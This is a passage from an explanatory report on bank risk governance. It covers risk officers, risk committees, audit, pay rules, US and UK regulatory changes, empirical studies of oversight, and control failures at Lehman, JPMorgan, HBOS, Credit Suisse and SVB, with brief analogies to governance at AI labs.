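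SR 26-2 leaves out generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly, so banks have to decide for themselves how to govern them. In July 2026, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) said the agencies planned to request information on both. The best-known bank rules on testing models therefore don't cover the kind of model that AI labs make, even when a bank uses it.

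### Auditors who check the checkers

Internal auditors examine the risk function as well as the traders. They must not help design or run the controls they audit, since they would be judging their own work. Under the Basel draft, they can see any of the bank's records, including the minutes of its decision-making bodies. The head of audit answers primarily to the board or its audit committee. If the bank dismisses the head of audit, it must disclose this publicly, as with the chief risk officer.

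Auditors usually review decisions after they are made, so they are unlikely to stop a bond desk's trade. They are better placed to find patterns, such as a desk that has asked for an exception to its limit every month and always got one. The limit then no longer restrains the desk, even if every form is in order.

### Pay and personal liability

Banks pay part of a trader's bonus later so that traders share in losses as well as gains. If the risks a trader took turn out badly, the bank can cancel the unpaid part, which bankers call malus. The bank can also recover money it has already paid, which is called clawback, for example if the trader broke the bank's rules or the figures behind the bonus were wrong.

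Suppose a trader earns a $1 million bonus each year for five years from a position that then collapses. The bank pays $400,000 of each bonus at once and the rest in three equal yearly instalments. After the payments due at the end of the fifth year, she has received $3.8 million, and the bank can cancel only the remaining $1.2 million. To recover more, the bank needs grounds for clawback, and the trader must still have the money. Deferral is weakest against tail risk, the risk of rare but very large losses, because many good years may come before the bad one.

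The Basel draft says banks should set the pay of risk and audit staff independently of the business those staff oversee. Pay should depend mainly on how well they do their own jobs, so a risk manager would not earn more just because the bond desk had a good year.

The UK went further by making senior people personally answerable, as the parliamentary commission had recommended. Under its Senior Managers Regime, which began in March 2016, a bank must give regulators a statement of what each senior manager is responsible for. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can fine or ban that manager, but must first show that he or she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Parliament first planned to make managers prove they had taken such steps, but dropped the idea before it took effect. Under a separate criminal offence, senior managers whose reckless decisions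 cause a bank to fail can be jailed for up to seven years.

The "reasonable steps" test avoids the excessive caution that a very large penalty caused in the lab example, because managers who take proper care are not penalized even if the bank loses money. But they may protect themselves by writing a careful memo and then letting the trade go ahead.

The penalties can also be small next to a banker's pay. In 2023 the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca £81,620. He was chief information officer at TSB when the bank's move to a new computer system in 2018 locked many customers out of their accounts.

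The UK is easing both kinds of pressure on individuals. In July 2025 the government and regulators proposed to lighten the Senior Managers Regime. That October the regulators cut the wait for the most senior bankers' full bonuses from up to eight years to four.

### Which banks the rules cover

The OCC has the most detailed American rules on the three lines. In 2010 it began telling large banks informally what it expected, and in 2014 it turned this into written guidelines, the "heightened standards". These cover risk appetite, limits, breaches, audit and pay. In them, the OCC also asks directors to question management and, when necessary, oppose it.

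| Rules | Date | Banks covered | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel principles | 2015 | All, in proportion to size and risk | Current; restatement in draft |
| Federal Reserve risk committee rule | 2014, revised 2019 | Holding companies with $50 billion or more in assets | In force in July |
| OCC heightened standards | 2014 | National banks with $50 billion or more | OCC has proposed a $700 billion threshold |
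| Guidance on models | 2011, replaced 2026 | Mainly banks above $30 billion | Departures no longer draw criticism |

Regulators had already raised one of these thresholds before the latest round of changes. The Federal Reserve's risk committee rule originally covered listed holding companies with as little as $10 billion in assets. Since the 2019 revision, the threshold has been $50 billion, and a separate section covers companies with $100 billion or more.

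The Basel Committee (2026), which asked for comments by 26 June, seems to have simplified its guidance more than weakened it. Starling, a company that follows bank governance, reported that the committee had cut the volume of its guidance by about 75 per cent and did not intend to introduce new expectations.

### American supervisors step back

The OCC's proposal would change much more. Raising the threshold to $700 billion would reduce the number of institutions under the heightened standards from 38 to eight (Federal Register, 2025). The OCC could still apply the standards to a smaller bank that is highly complex or unusually risky, but it expects to do so only in extraordinary circumstances. It also asked whether to rescind the standards altogether. As of early September, the OCC's published list of final rules did not include the change (OCC, 2026).

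The OCC argues that the standards are too prescriptive for most banks. It says directors spend time satisfying detailed requirements when they could be addressing the bank's main risks, and examiners spend theirs on paperwork. The agency cites Jeremy Newell, who told Congress after the bank failures of 2023 that supervisors concentrated on processes instead of a bank's financial condition. The UK commission had made a similar complaint about box-ticking inside banks. It called for named individuals to carry more responsibility, whereas the OCC wants to give most banks more freedom to design their own controls.

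A poor process is often the only warning before a loss, though the OCC has a point about the cost. When a bond desk exceeds its limit and nobody tells the risk committee, the bank may not have lost any money yet. Examiners who wait until the financial danger is clear lose the chance to step in while the problem is still easy to fix.

Bank supervisors are now more likely to wait before acting. In August 2026 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, finalized a rule that directs examiners to focus on material financial risks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). The rule also sets a higher threshold for formal criticism and gives banks more responsibility for managing their own risks (Sanneh, 2026, *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks*). A month later the head of the OCC, Jonathan Gould,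 limited how many days examiners may spend at a bank (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC's Gould limiting examiner time at banks*). The agency had already withdrawn its guidelines on how banks with at least $100 billion in assets should plan to recover from a crisis (ABA Banking Journal, 2026, *OCC rescinds recovery standards for larger banks*).

These changes run against a proposal that Arndorfer and Minto (2015) made in *The "four lines of defence model" for financial institutions*. They argued that the three lines were not enough, because traders had the wrong incentives, risk staff often lacked independence or skill, and internal auditors could misjudge where the risks were. They proposed treating supervisors and external auditors as a fourth line, sharing information closely with internal audit. A fourth line could create its own false security if bankers assumed that an examiner would catch whatever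 they missed, but it would also give a risk officer an ally whom the chief executive can't dismiss.

If the OCC's proposal took effect, the chief risk officer at a national bank with $300 billion in assets would still have a risk committee and report directly to it. But the bank would no longer have to follow the OCC's standards on limit breaches, including when to tell the regulator about them. If the chief executive overruled her on the bond desk's exception, she would depend more on the directors' support.

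## Did stronger risk oversight make banks safer?

Loosening the rules on risk officers and committees matters only if they made banks safer. Economists have tested this by comparing American banks with stronger and weaker risk oversight. Banks whose risk officers had high rank and pay tended to do better in the 2008 crisis. But when the law required banks to set up risk committees, researchers found no resulting drop in risk.

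### Banks with powerful risk officers

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed bank holding companies, which held 78 per cent of the American banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They went through the companies' filings for 1994 to 2009 and recorded six things about each bank every year:

- whether it had a chief risk officer
- whether that officer ranked as an executive officer
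- whether the officer was among the five highest-paid executives
- how the officer's pay, leaving out shares and options, compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the committee overseeing risk had experience in banking or finance
- whether that committee met more often than average

They combined the six items into one index, using a statistical method that gives most weight to those that tend to rise and fall together. Whether a bank had a chief risk officer would have been a weak measure by itself. In 1994, 40 per cent of the banks had one, counting credit or compliance chiefs with company-wide duties, and by 2008 they all did. Even in 2009, only 43.5 per cent had a risk officer among their five highest-paid executives.

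Ellul and Yerramilli's main measure of tail risk was the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year, about 12 or 13 days. The average fall was 4.7 per cent. A bank whose index was one standard deviation higher, a typical gap between banks, had 5.4 per cent less tail risk the following year. When they compared each bank with itself in other years, the reduction was 13.2 per cent. An average fall of 4.7 per cent would therefore shrink to about 4.4 per cent by the first estimate and 4.1 per cent by the second.

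Banks that scored higher before the crisis also had fewer bad loans, higher profits and about 11 per cent less tail risk in 2007 and 2008. Ellul and Yerramilli warn against relying on the size of these effects, because banks differ in ways the data don't capture. They also couldn't establish that these banks had avoided the mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis. An early result suggested they had, but it disappeared once the analysis controlled more fully for bank size.

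Banks with strong risk functions earned higher returns for shareholders than other banks did in the crisis years, but their returns were no different in ordinary years. So a risk officer arguing for a tighter limit in 2005 could not have cited the share price as evidence.

The main index leaves out whom the risk officer reports to, but Ellul and Yerramilli found similar results with a seven-part index that included reporting to the board. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) examined reporting lines in up to 372 US banks. Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had higher shareholder returns in 2007 and 2008. Having a risk committee made no difference.

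These studies mostly judge a bank by its own profits or share price, but *Financial regulation and securitization* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2009) looked at defaults on subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit. Lenders often made these loans to sell them to investors, so they had less reason to check whether borrowers could repay. The paper measured a risk manager's power by his share of the total pay of the lender's five highest-paid executives. Loans from lenders with more powerful risk managers defaulted less often.

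Keys and colleagues found that strong risk departments only partly offset the incentive to lend carelessly. This is the banking result closest to an AI lab's situation, because much of the harm from careless lending fell on people outside the company. The researchers also found that more heavily regulated lenders made worse loans. They suggest that lightly regulated lenders may have been more careful because their funding was fragile.

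### Cautious banks may hire strong risk officers

None of these comparisons proves that risk officers caused the better results. A cautious bank may hire a powerful risk officer, but it might have avoided dangerous loans without one.

Suppose there are 100 banks. In a crisis, each of the 50 cautious banks loses $1 billion and each of the 50 bold ones loses $3 billion. Risk officers have no effect on these losses, but 40 of the cautious banks have a powerful risk officer and only 10 of the bold banks do. Banks with a powerful risk officer then lose $1.4 billion on average, and the others lose $2.6 billion. Someone comparing the two groups would wrongly conclude that powerful risk officers cut losses by almost half.

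The error can also go the other way, because a bank that plans to take big risks has a greater need for a powerful risk officer. Suppose powerful officers halve losses, but 40 of the bold banks have one and only 10 of the cautious banks do. The average loss is $1.3 billion with a powerful officer and $1.4 billion without one, so the officers appear to have almost no effect.

Ellul and Yerramilli found signs of both patterns. Risk functions were stronger at banks with less capital, more derivatives trading and chief executives whose pay rewarded volatile share prices, which suggests that riskier banks saw more need for them. But the banks that suffered most in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk functions than other banks over the following decade and didn't strengthen them any faster. A bank's attitude to risk seems to last, and it may shape both the bank's lending and the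 standing of its risk officer. *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance* (2015), a review of this research, notes that the limited evidence suggests strong risk functions result from a bank's wider governance.

Comparing a bank with itself over time removes the effect of a permanently cautious culture, but not the effect of a new chief executive who cuts risky lending and promotes the risk officer in the same year. To address this, Ellul and Yerramilli used how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk functions between 1998 and 2000 to predict each bank's own index from 2001 onwards. A bank doesn't choose its peers' reforms, so the predicted part of its index shouldn't reflect changes in its own attitude to risk.

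The link with lower tail risk held in this test. The test isn't conclusive, because banks of similar size may also have reacted alike to the markets and to a 1999 law that let banks enter new businesses. Ellul and Yerramilli think that strong risk functions restrain banks, and that changes in a bank's appetite for risk affect both its risk function and its tail risk. They say these two explanations are very hard to separate.

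### When the law required a committee

A legal requirement avoids part of this problem, because a bank that sets up a risk committee to comply with the law isn't necessarily cautious. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 originally required a risk committee at listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets, and also required a chief risk officer at those with at least $50 billion. Some banks already had what the law required, and others had to add it.

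*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) studied 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. It compared the change in risk at banks that had to add a risk committee or risk officer with the change at banks that already had one. Bank risk fell after the law passed, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have made the new committees look effective.

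Suppose the average loss on a bank's worst days fell from 6 to 3 per cent at the banks that had to set up new committees, and from 7 to 4 per cent at the banks that already complied. The fall is 3 percentage points in both groups, so the new committees explain none of it. The comparison also removes the effects of other parts of the Dodd-Frank Act, such as stress tests, if they affected both groups equally.

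Balasubramanyan and colleagues also compared banks above and below the $10 billion threshold. A bank with $11 billion in assets is much like one with $9 billion, except that only the larger one had to have a risk committee. But they set the lower limit for their sample at $3 billion, the size at which Federal Reserve monitoring begins, and the upper limit at $17 billion. Such a wide range makes the two groups less alike.

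Neither comparison showed that the requirements reduced risk. The researchers later extended the data to 2018 and ran 120 versions of the analysis, with five measures of risk. According to their summary, *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023), risk was significantly lower in 3 per cent of the versions and significantly higher in 14 per cent, with no clear effect in the remaining 83 per cent. Many versions reuse the same banks, so the 14 per cent is weak evidence that oversight made banks riskier.

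Banks paid more attention to risk after the crisis. The average annual report used the word "risk" 170 times in 2005 and 322 times in 2015. But according to the business school Drexel LeBow's account of the research, the increase was unrelated to the committee and risk officer requirements.

*Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2026) uses data from 2003 to 2018 and separates banks that set up a risk committee before 2010 from those that waited until the law required one. Banks that waited were no less risky after setting one up, on any of the study's measures. Banks that acted earlier had lower tail risk, although their share prices became more volatile overall.

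Directors' expertise also mattered at the banks that acted early. Where half the committee's members had risk expertise, bad loans were lower by 0.25 per cent of assets than where none did, a large difference given that bad loans averaged about 0.5 per cent of assets at banks with a committee in 2006. Banks with more experts also earned more for each unit of risk. But an MBA was enough to count as expertise. And a bank that recruits experts before anyone requires it probably takes risk seriously in other ways, so selection may again explain some of the difference.

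At banks that waited, more expertise was associated with higher loan losses and higher profits. Good oversight can lead a bank to take more risk, because a board that trusts its risk figures may decide the bank can handle it. Another possible explanation is "moral licensing", in which people who have done something responsible feel freer to do something risky. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, whose work Balasubramanyan and colleagues cite, found that banks took more risk with derivatives after hiring a chief risk officer, and attributed this to moral licensing.

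### How much weight the null results can bear

The Dodd-Frank studies may understate what oversight can do. Ellul and Yerramilli found the clearest benefits in 2007 and 2008, during the financial crisis. The United States had no comparable banking crisis from 2011 to 2018, so a committee that would have prevented a disaster in one had little chance to show it.

The banks that the law required to set up a risk committee may also have been the ones that needed it least. Stulz and colleagues argue that a bank making ordinary loans can leave risk to its audit committee or full board, because directors can learn most of what they need to know from the accounts. Before the law, separate risk committees were more common at large, complex banks with little spare capital. At a simpler bank, a separate committee might have repeated work that other directors were already doing.

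The crisis evidence is also less settled than Ellul and Yerramilli's results suggest. Stulz and colleagues identified 61 banks with more than $10 billion in assets in 2006, 24 of which had a separate risk committee. Those 24 had no less tail risk and no fewer bad loans than the others in 2007 and 2008, and expertise on the committee made no detectable difference. By contrast, when Ellul and Yerramilli split their index, they found that directors' experience and frequent meetings explained most of the lower tail risk in those years. Ellul and Yerramilli included committees that handled both audit and risk, while Stulz and colleagues left them out. With so few banks, small differences in method can change the results.

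Researchers also disagree about what a good outcome is. In 2012, Beltratti and Stulz found that banks with more shareholder-friendly boards did worse in the crisis. Such boards may welcome risks whose losses fall partly on depositors and taxpayers.

The same year, Erkens, Hung and Matos studied 296 financial firms in 30 countries and found that those with more independent boards had worse share returns, partly because these boards raised more new capital during the crisis. This protected the firms' lenders at the expense of existing shareholders. A safe decision can therefore lower share returns, which is a reason for caution about studies that judge risk oversight by returns, including Aebi and colleagues'. Similarly, an AI lab's independent directors may protect the public or the investors, depending on whose interests they think they serve.

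### What a powerful risk function has

The more favourable studies measured things that are hard for a bank to provide, such as risk staff who are among the best-paid executives and have direct access to the board, or directors who understand the business. The Dodd-Frank studies mostly measured whether a bank had a risk committee or a risk officer. Balasubramanyan and colleagues could check whether a committee was separate, had an independent chair and met at least quarterly. They couldn't tell from public filings whether its members understood risk management, which the law also required.

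When Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, only the combined index had a clear link with tail risk. The risk officer's relative pay and the quality of the board's oversight had no clear link when measured separately. A risk officer may need both the standing to find a problem and directors with enough expertise to follow her argument.

Regulators could write rules about pay and expertise, but nobody has tested whether this would work. *Risk governance*, a study of the OCC's heightened standards, found that banks performed better when their boards adopted the recommended practices on risk appetite. This suggests detailed standards can help, but the banks that adopted the practices most fully may also have been better run. If the OCC's proposal lets most of these banks drop the practices, researchers could see whether their risk rises.

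In 2017, Stulz and colleagues interviewed 19 chairs of risk committees, 14 of them at banks, about how their committees worked. The interviews averaged over two hours each. The chairs regularly talked to the chief risk officer without the chief executive present, and at most of the banks the committee also held private sessions with the risk officer. One chair said that a good relationship with the officer meant the committee heard about surprises early.

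Stulz and colleagues concluded that the committees monitored actively and didn't just approve whatever management proposed. But people who chair committees are likely to describe them favourably. When asked how often they disagreed with management about risk policy, the chairs averaged 1.7 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5. Management may have brought them only proposals they would accept, as the trader did in the earlier model, or the chairs may seldom have objected to anything.

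The chairs said their committees spent about 54 per cent of meeting time on regulatory matters, much of it preparing for inspections or dealing with the results. This supports the OCC's complaint that detailed rules take up directors' time. It may also help explain why committees set up to satisfy the law had so little visible effect.

### From loan losses to AI accidents

The banking finding that applies best to AI labs is that creating a committee or a job title may change very little. Researchers couldn't detect a benefit from requiring banks to have a committee, even though banks had years of loss data and supervisors who read the committees' minutes. A lab's committee has less information and usually no outside supervisor. But banks already had audit committees and examiners watching their risks, so a new committee had less to add. A lab with almost no independent oversight could gain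 more from its first serious committee.

The size of the favourable results is much less useful. A 13 per cent reduction in tail risk refers to a dozen or so bad days on the stock market each year, so it doesn't indicate how much a strong safety team would reduce the chance of an accident that has never happened. Banking has the same problem, because an unusually large loss may bear little relation to ordinary bad days, but banks at least have past crises to study.

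The results should transfer better to harms that labs can count, such as how often a model helps with a prohibited request, or how many security faults customers find after release. A safety officer can compare these numbers with her team's predictions, as a bank's validators compare its models' predictions with what happened. The work on subprime loans suggests that a safety officer's rank and pay could matter even when outsiders suffer most of the harm. But investors could trace a bad mortgage to the lender that made it, and nobody may be able to tell which model, if any, helped someone build a weapon.

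The selection problem is also worse for labs. A lab with a strong safety committee and few accidents may owe its record to the committee, to cautious founders or to luck. Balasubramanyan and colleagues had 980 yearly observations of banks and still couldn't rule out a modest effect. Six labs observed for five years would provide only 30 observations. With so few cases, researchers will learn more from records of particular decisions that show who objected, what they knew and what the company did next.

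## How did bank controls fail when profits were at stake?

Official inquiries can often show the moment a control stopped working. Investigators have reconstructed such moments at HBOS, Lehman Brothers, JPMorgan, Credit Suisse and Silicon Valley Bank. All five banks had limits, committees and risk staff. The same few mechanisms recur:

| What went wrong | Clearest case | Also happened at |
|---|---|---|
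| The bank raised a limit that stood in its way | Lehman | JPMorgan, Credit Suisse |
| The bank changed how it measured risk | JPMorgan | Lehman, Credit Suisse, Silicon Valley Bank |
| Executives removed or overruled the people who objected | HBOS | Lehman |
| Warnings never reached the board | Credit Suisse | Lehman, in part |
| The top risk post stood empty | Silicon Valley Bank | |

### A limit that kept rising

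In 2006 the American investment bank Lehman Brothers began to keep more of the property investments and risky corporate loans it had previously sold on. Its main control on the total was a firm-wide risk appetite limit. Lehman's *SEC Risk Appetite, Risk Equity Review for CSE* (2005) defined risk appetite as the revenue the firm was "prepared to lose" in a year. Staff compared the bank's risk with the limit every day. If the bank exceeded the limit, a committee of top executives, including the chief risk officer, had to decide what to do.

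At the end of 2006, Lehman raised its risk limit from $2.3 billion to $3.3 billion. Valukas (2010), who investigated the bank's collapse for the bankruptcy court, found in *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* that the chief risk officer, Madelyn Antoncic, had argued for $2.6 or $2.7 billion. Lehman had also changed the formula behind the limit, and the old formula would have given a figure several hundred million dollars lower.

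In May 2007 Lehman committed to buying Archstone, a large owner of apartment buildings. The deal included a $2.3 billion stake that Lehman hoped to resell quickly. Risk staff normally counted a deal toward the bank's risk limit as soon as the bank committed to it, but they left this stake out for almost three months because they thought their first estimates of its risk were unreasonable. If they had counted it, Lehman would have been over the limit for much of the summer.

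Staff added the stake in August, and Lehman raised the limit to $3.5 billion in September and later to $4 billion. The formula tied the limit to expected revenue, so a slowdown should have lowered it. In late August, days before the first increase, Antoncic had pointed to a likely slowdown.

The board learned of this late and only in part. On 11 September, management told the directors on the finance and risk committee that Lehman was within its limit. That was true of the August average, but the bank was $97 million over on the day of the meeting. In October the finance chief, Christopher O'Meara, told the full board about the excess. He gave the previous month's average, $3.7 billion, when that day's figure was about $4.27 billion, 22 per cent over the limit. He also had the limit removed from the chart directors usually saw. O'Meara told Valukas he preferred to explain the excess in person.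 Directors said they would have wanted to discuss the details, though none said knowing them would have changed their views.

Lehman's stress tests, which estimate losses in a crisis, left out its property and private equity investments. When staff included them in 2008, one test estimated a loss of $13.4 billion, of which $10.9 billion came from investments that the earlier tests had excluded. Nobody showed these results to senior management. Lehman filed for bankruptcy that September, and CNNMoney (2010) called it the largest such filing in financial history.

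Valukas found that Lehman's management had disregarded or overruled its risk controls "on a regular basis". He found grounds for claims over how Lehman had made its debts look smaller in its accounts, but too little evidence to claim that officers or directors had breached their duties in managing risk. The risk limits were internal guides that management could legally exceed, and Delaware law protects most business decisions, including bad ones. Anthropic is also a Delaware company, so shareholders might find it just as hard to sue its directors for exceeding an internal safety limit.

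### A model that halved the risk

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. In early 2012 it built a huge position in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. Rival traders nicknamed the man behind the trades the "London Whale".

In January the office went over its value-at-risk limit, and JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, approved a temporary increase in the limit for the whole bank. The office then adopted a new model, as the bond desk in the earlier example had considered doing. The new model cut the office's value at risk from $132 million to $66 million, according to the US Senate's 2013 report on the losses, but the trades were no safer.

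Regulators had issued their guidance on effective challenge only nine months earlier. JPMorgan's reviewers were independent of the traders, but they approved the model even though it relied on staff copying figures between spreadsheets by hand. They also needed to ask how the new model would affect the amount of risk the limit allowed. If a model halves the measured risk of every position and the limit stays the same, traders can take twice as much risk. A better model may well produce lower risk estimates, but the bank then has to lower the limit to match.

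Other measures still gave warnings. The Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits in the first four months of 2012. ABI's *Senate Panel Says JPMorgan Misled Regulators and Investors Ignored Risks* reports that in February one gauge projected a possible loss of $6.3 billion, which a key risk manager dismissed as "garbage". The traders therefore didn't have to reject the warning themselves. The bank eventually lost more than $6 billion, though the close match is partly luck, because the gauge estimated an extreme loss over a year and didn't predict that one would happen.

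The Senate report also accused the office of mispricing its positions to hide hundreds of millions of dollars of losses, in a passage quoted in Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*. A risk officer who relied on the office's own prices would have underestimated the losses.

### Removing the people who object

The merger of Halifax and Bank of Scotland in 2001 created HBOS, a British bank. Each of its divisions had risk staff, and a central risk function oversaw them. Paul Moore, the head of group regulatory risk, warned about the bank's risky practices in 2004, according to a later article in The Herald. James Crosby, the chief executive, dismissed him that year.

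Moore told MPs in 2009 that HBOS had dismissed him for warning that it was growing too fast, and had replaced him with a sales manager who had no experience in risk. HBOS denied that it had dismissed him for his warnings. It pointed to an investigation by KPMG that had rejected his claims, but KPMG was also the bank's auditor.

By 1 October 2008 HBOS was nearly unable to pay its debts and asked the Bank of England for emergency support, according to Finextra's *MPs say FCA should lose enforcement powers after Hbos failures*. IBTimes UK put the bailout's cost to taxpayers at £20.5 billion. The chairman of the parliamentary commission on banking standards blamed the bank's failure on losses in its corporate, international and treasury divisions, which would have made it insolvent even if it had kept its funding (UK Parliament, *Failure of HBOS linked to “colossal failure of senior management”*,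 2013).

Moore had mainly worried about how HBOS sold products to ordinary customers, so the bank didn't dismiss him for predicting the losses that ruined it. His case matters more as a sign of the risk function's low standing. The commission found that the divisions held the real power, and that later heads of group risk lacked experience and saw their future careers elsewhere in the bank. The finding about careers fits the model of the trader and the risk manager, in which the prospect of a better job on the business side weakens the risk manager's resolve. The commission described the board as "a model of self-delusion, of the triumph of process over purpose" (quoted by the blog Corporate Law and Governance, 2013).

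At Lehman, some of the objections came from people who ran a business. Michael Gelband, the head of fixed income, and his colleagues opposed several large corporate loans because the returns didn't justify the risk. His division carried the loans on its books but split the income equally with the investment bankers, who bore none of the risk. So Lehman's chief executive, Richard Fuld, saw the objection as an attempt to get a larger share of the profits.

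Antoncic opposed many of the same loans. When the head of the committee that approved them said he liked all the deals, she replied that he could like one or another but not all of them at once. Valukas cited press reports that Lehman removed both Gelband and Antoncic in 2007 because they opposed its growing holdings of risky investments.

### Warnings that stopped below the top

Credit Suisse's staff measured the risk from a client, Archegos, for a year before it caused a loss. Archegos invested the fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager. It used swaps, contracts under which the bank paid Archegos any gains on a set of shares and Archegos paid the bank for any losses. If Archegos couldn't pay, the bank would bear the loss.

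Credit Suisse protected itself with margin, money that a client puts down in advance. In 2019 Archegos asked for a lower rate and said that another bank charged less. Credit Suisse cut the margin on new swaps from an average of 20 per cent to 7.5 per cent, according to its *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), which the law firm Paul Weiss prepared for a committee of the bank's directors. On shares worth $100, the new margin of $7.50 covered a 7.5 per cent fall in price. The dollar amount stayed fixed when prices rose, so if the shares doubled to $200, it covered a fall of less than 4 per cent.

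Two groups at Credit Suisse were responsible for monitoring the risk from Archegos. A risk unit inside the business set the margin. An independent credit risk department set limits of $20 million on the bank's potential exposure if Archegos defaulted and $250 million on the bank's loss in a market crash.

By August 2020 the first figure was almost $530 million and the second was over $800 million. Staff doubted the first because the bank had recently changed the calculation. The business argued that the test used for the second, "Severe Equity Crash", was too harsh for Archegos, and the credit risk department agreed to use a milder one, "Bad Week". Even under that test, Archegos was at nearly twice the limit. Early in 2021 the department lowered Archegos's credit rating but raised the two limits to $50 million and $500 million.

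The analyst who covered Archegos told his supervisor that the risk unit inside the business was no longer reliable. Its head had died suddenly, and the bank had replaced him with a salesman who had looked after Archegos for years. The supervisor agreed, but when they raised the matter with the unit, it told them it was making progress.

Their concerns also reached a new committee of senior investment bankers and risk officers. Credit Suisse had created the committee after losing $214 million on another fund in March 2020. Its job was to identify clients whose risks were large compared with the fees they paid. The committee discussed Archegos in September 2020 but set no deadline for ending the breaches, and it didn't discuss Archegos again for more than five months.

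In February 2021 the bank's engineers calculated that its standard rules for other trades would require another $3 billion of margin from Archegos. Investigators found no evidence that the former salesman passed this figure to the credit risk department. He instead asked for looser rules that would have required about $1.3 billion. In March the committee decided that if Archegos didn't agree to new terms soon, the bank should ask for $250 million. Over the following two weeks the bank paid Archegos $2.4 billion, mostly gains on its shares that Archegos was entitled to withdraw.

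Credit Suisse's group chief risk officer and the head of its investment bank could not recall hearing of Archegos before 24 March. Archegos defaulted two days later, and the bank lost about $5.5 billion.

The investigators found no fraud by the bank's staff and no gap in the design of its controls. The systems had identified the risk, but people had failed to act on it. Even the credit risk department, part of the second line, made the first line's commercial argument. It supported a temporary increase in one limit partly because a sudden demand for margin could "result in irreversible damage to the client relationship".

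Credit Suisse's directors commissioned this inquiry, and its finding that nobody had told the board was in their interest. But the report also blamed a culture of aggressive risk-taking and careless cost-cutting, for which senior leaders are usually responsible. The bank later set strict time limits for ending breaches, though the committee could have set them at its first meeting.

### Eight months without a risk officer

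Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies, was large enough that the Federal Reserve required it to have a chief risk officer. Laura Izurieta stopped doing that job in April 2022 and left the bank in October, according to Insurance Journal's *SVB's Lack of Risk Officer Emerges as Focus in Fed Probe* (2023). Her successor, Kim Olson, started in December, so the bank had no working chief risk officer for about eight months while interest rates rose quickly.

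The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. Its own measure of this risk was over the limit. In April 2022, the month Izurieta stepped back, the bank changed an assumption about how long customers would keep their deposits.

Suppose higher interest rates would cut the value of a bank's bonds by $10 billion. The bank would offset part of that loss if customers left their money in accounts that pay little interest. If it assumes they will stay for three years, the gain might be $4 billion and the net loss $6 billion. If it assumes six years, the gain might be $8 billion and the net loss $2 billion. If the bank's limit on the net loss is $3 billion, it can get back under the limit by switching to the longer assumption, without selling any bonds.

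Silicon Valley Bank's customers left much sooner than any such model assumed. They withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023, and regulators closed the bank the next day. The Federal Reserve's review (2023) found that the board and management had failed to manage the bank's risks, and that the Fed's own supervisors had done too little about the weaknesses they found. The review called the collapse "a textbook case of mismanagement" (quoted in Zahn, 2023, *Federal Reserve says it 'failed' in run up to Silicon Valley Bank*).

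The vacancy can't be the main cause, because the bank had bought most of the bonds before the vacancy began. A risk officer in the summer of 2022 could at best have pressed the bank to sell some bonds at a loss or to insure against further rises in interest rates. But with the post empty, nobody of that rank had the job of challenging the new assumption about deposits. The directors who tolerated the vacancy might also have ignored a risk officer.

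### Do inquiries only study failures?

Nobody appoints examiners to study banks that survive, so it is hard to tell whether the mechanisms in these cases cause failures or are just common across all banks.

Inquiries into bank failures can show how many of the failed banks had raised a limit, but not how many banks did so overall, so they can't establish on their own whether raising it contributed to failure. Suppose that 80 out of 100 banks raise a limit when it gets in the way, and that five of the 100 later fail, including four that had raised a limit. The failure rate is 5 per cent both among the 80 banks that raised a limit and among the 20 that didn't, so raising it made no difference. If only 40 banks had raised a limit, with the same four failures among them, the failure rate would be 10 per cent for those banks and under 2 per cent for the rest.

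Hindsight adds to the problem. Investigators who know the outcome can search millions of documents for an email that predicted it, and they have less reason to quote warnings that proved wrong. At the time, Lehman's managers and some government officials believed that the trouble in subprime mortgages wouldn't spread.

The objection is strong against claims about how often these mechanisms lead to disaster, but weaker against an account of how a particular control stopped working. O'Meara changed the chart before anyone knew that Lehman would fail, and the change made the excess harder to see whether or not the bank survived. The Credit Suisse case also allows a rough comparison, because several banks dealt with Archegos at the same time and some lost little or nothing. Part of that difference came from how quickly each bank sold its shares once the trouble began, so the comparison isn't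 a clean test of their risk departments.

The statistical studies of powerful risk officers cover both surviving and failed banks, and the more favourable studies broadly agree with the inquiries. A close look at a bank where people acted on a warning in time is also useful.

### Goldman Sachs in December 2006

At the end of 2006 Goldman Sachs, like Lehman, stood to lose money if American mortgages went bad. David Viniar was Goldman's finance chief and was also responsible for risk management. In *Testimony by David A. Viniar to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations*, he said that the bank revalued almost everything it owned at market prices each day and that he read the resulting profit and loss figures himself. In December, he said, the mortgage desk began to report losses day after day.

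Viniar called a meeting of the traders, their managers and staff from the independent risk and control groups. They went through the bank's positions and couldn't agree on where the market was heading. They decided to reduce the risk anyway, or in Viniar's phrase, to get "closer to home". Goldman's head of mortgages similarly told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that the message of the meeting was to cut risk and not to bet on prices moving either way.

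Goldman sold some of its mortgage investments and hedged others by buying positions that would gain if the investments lost value. According to Viniar, Goldman's residential mortgage business brought in less than $500 million in 2007, about 1 per cent of the bank's net revenue, and lost money over 2007 and 2008 combined.

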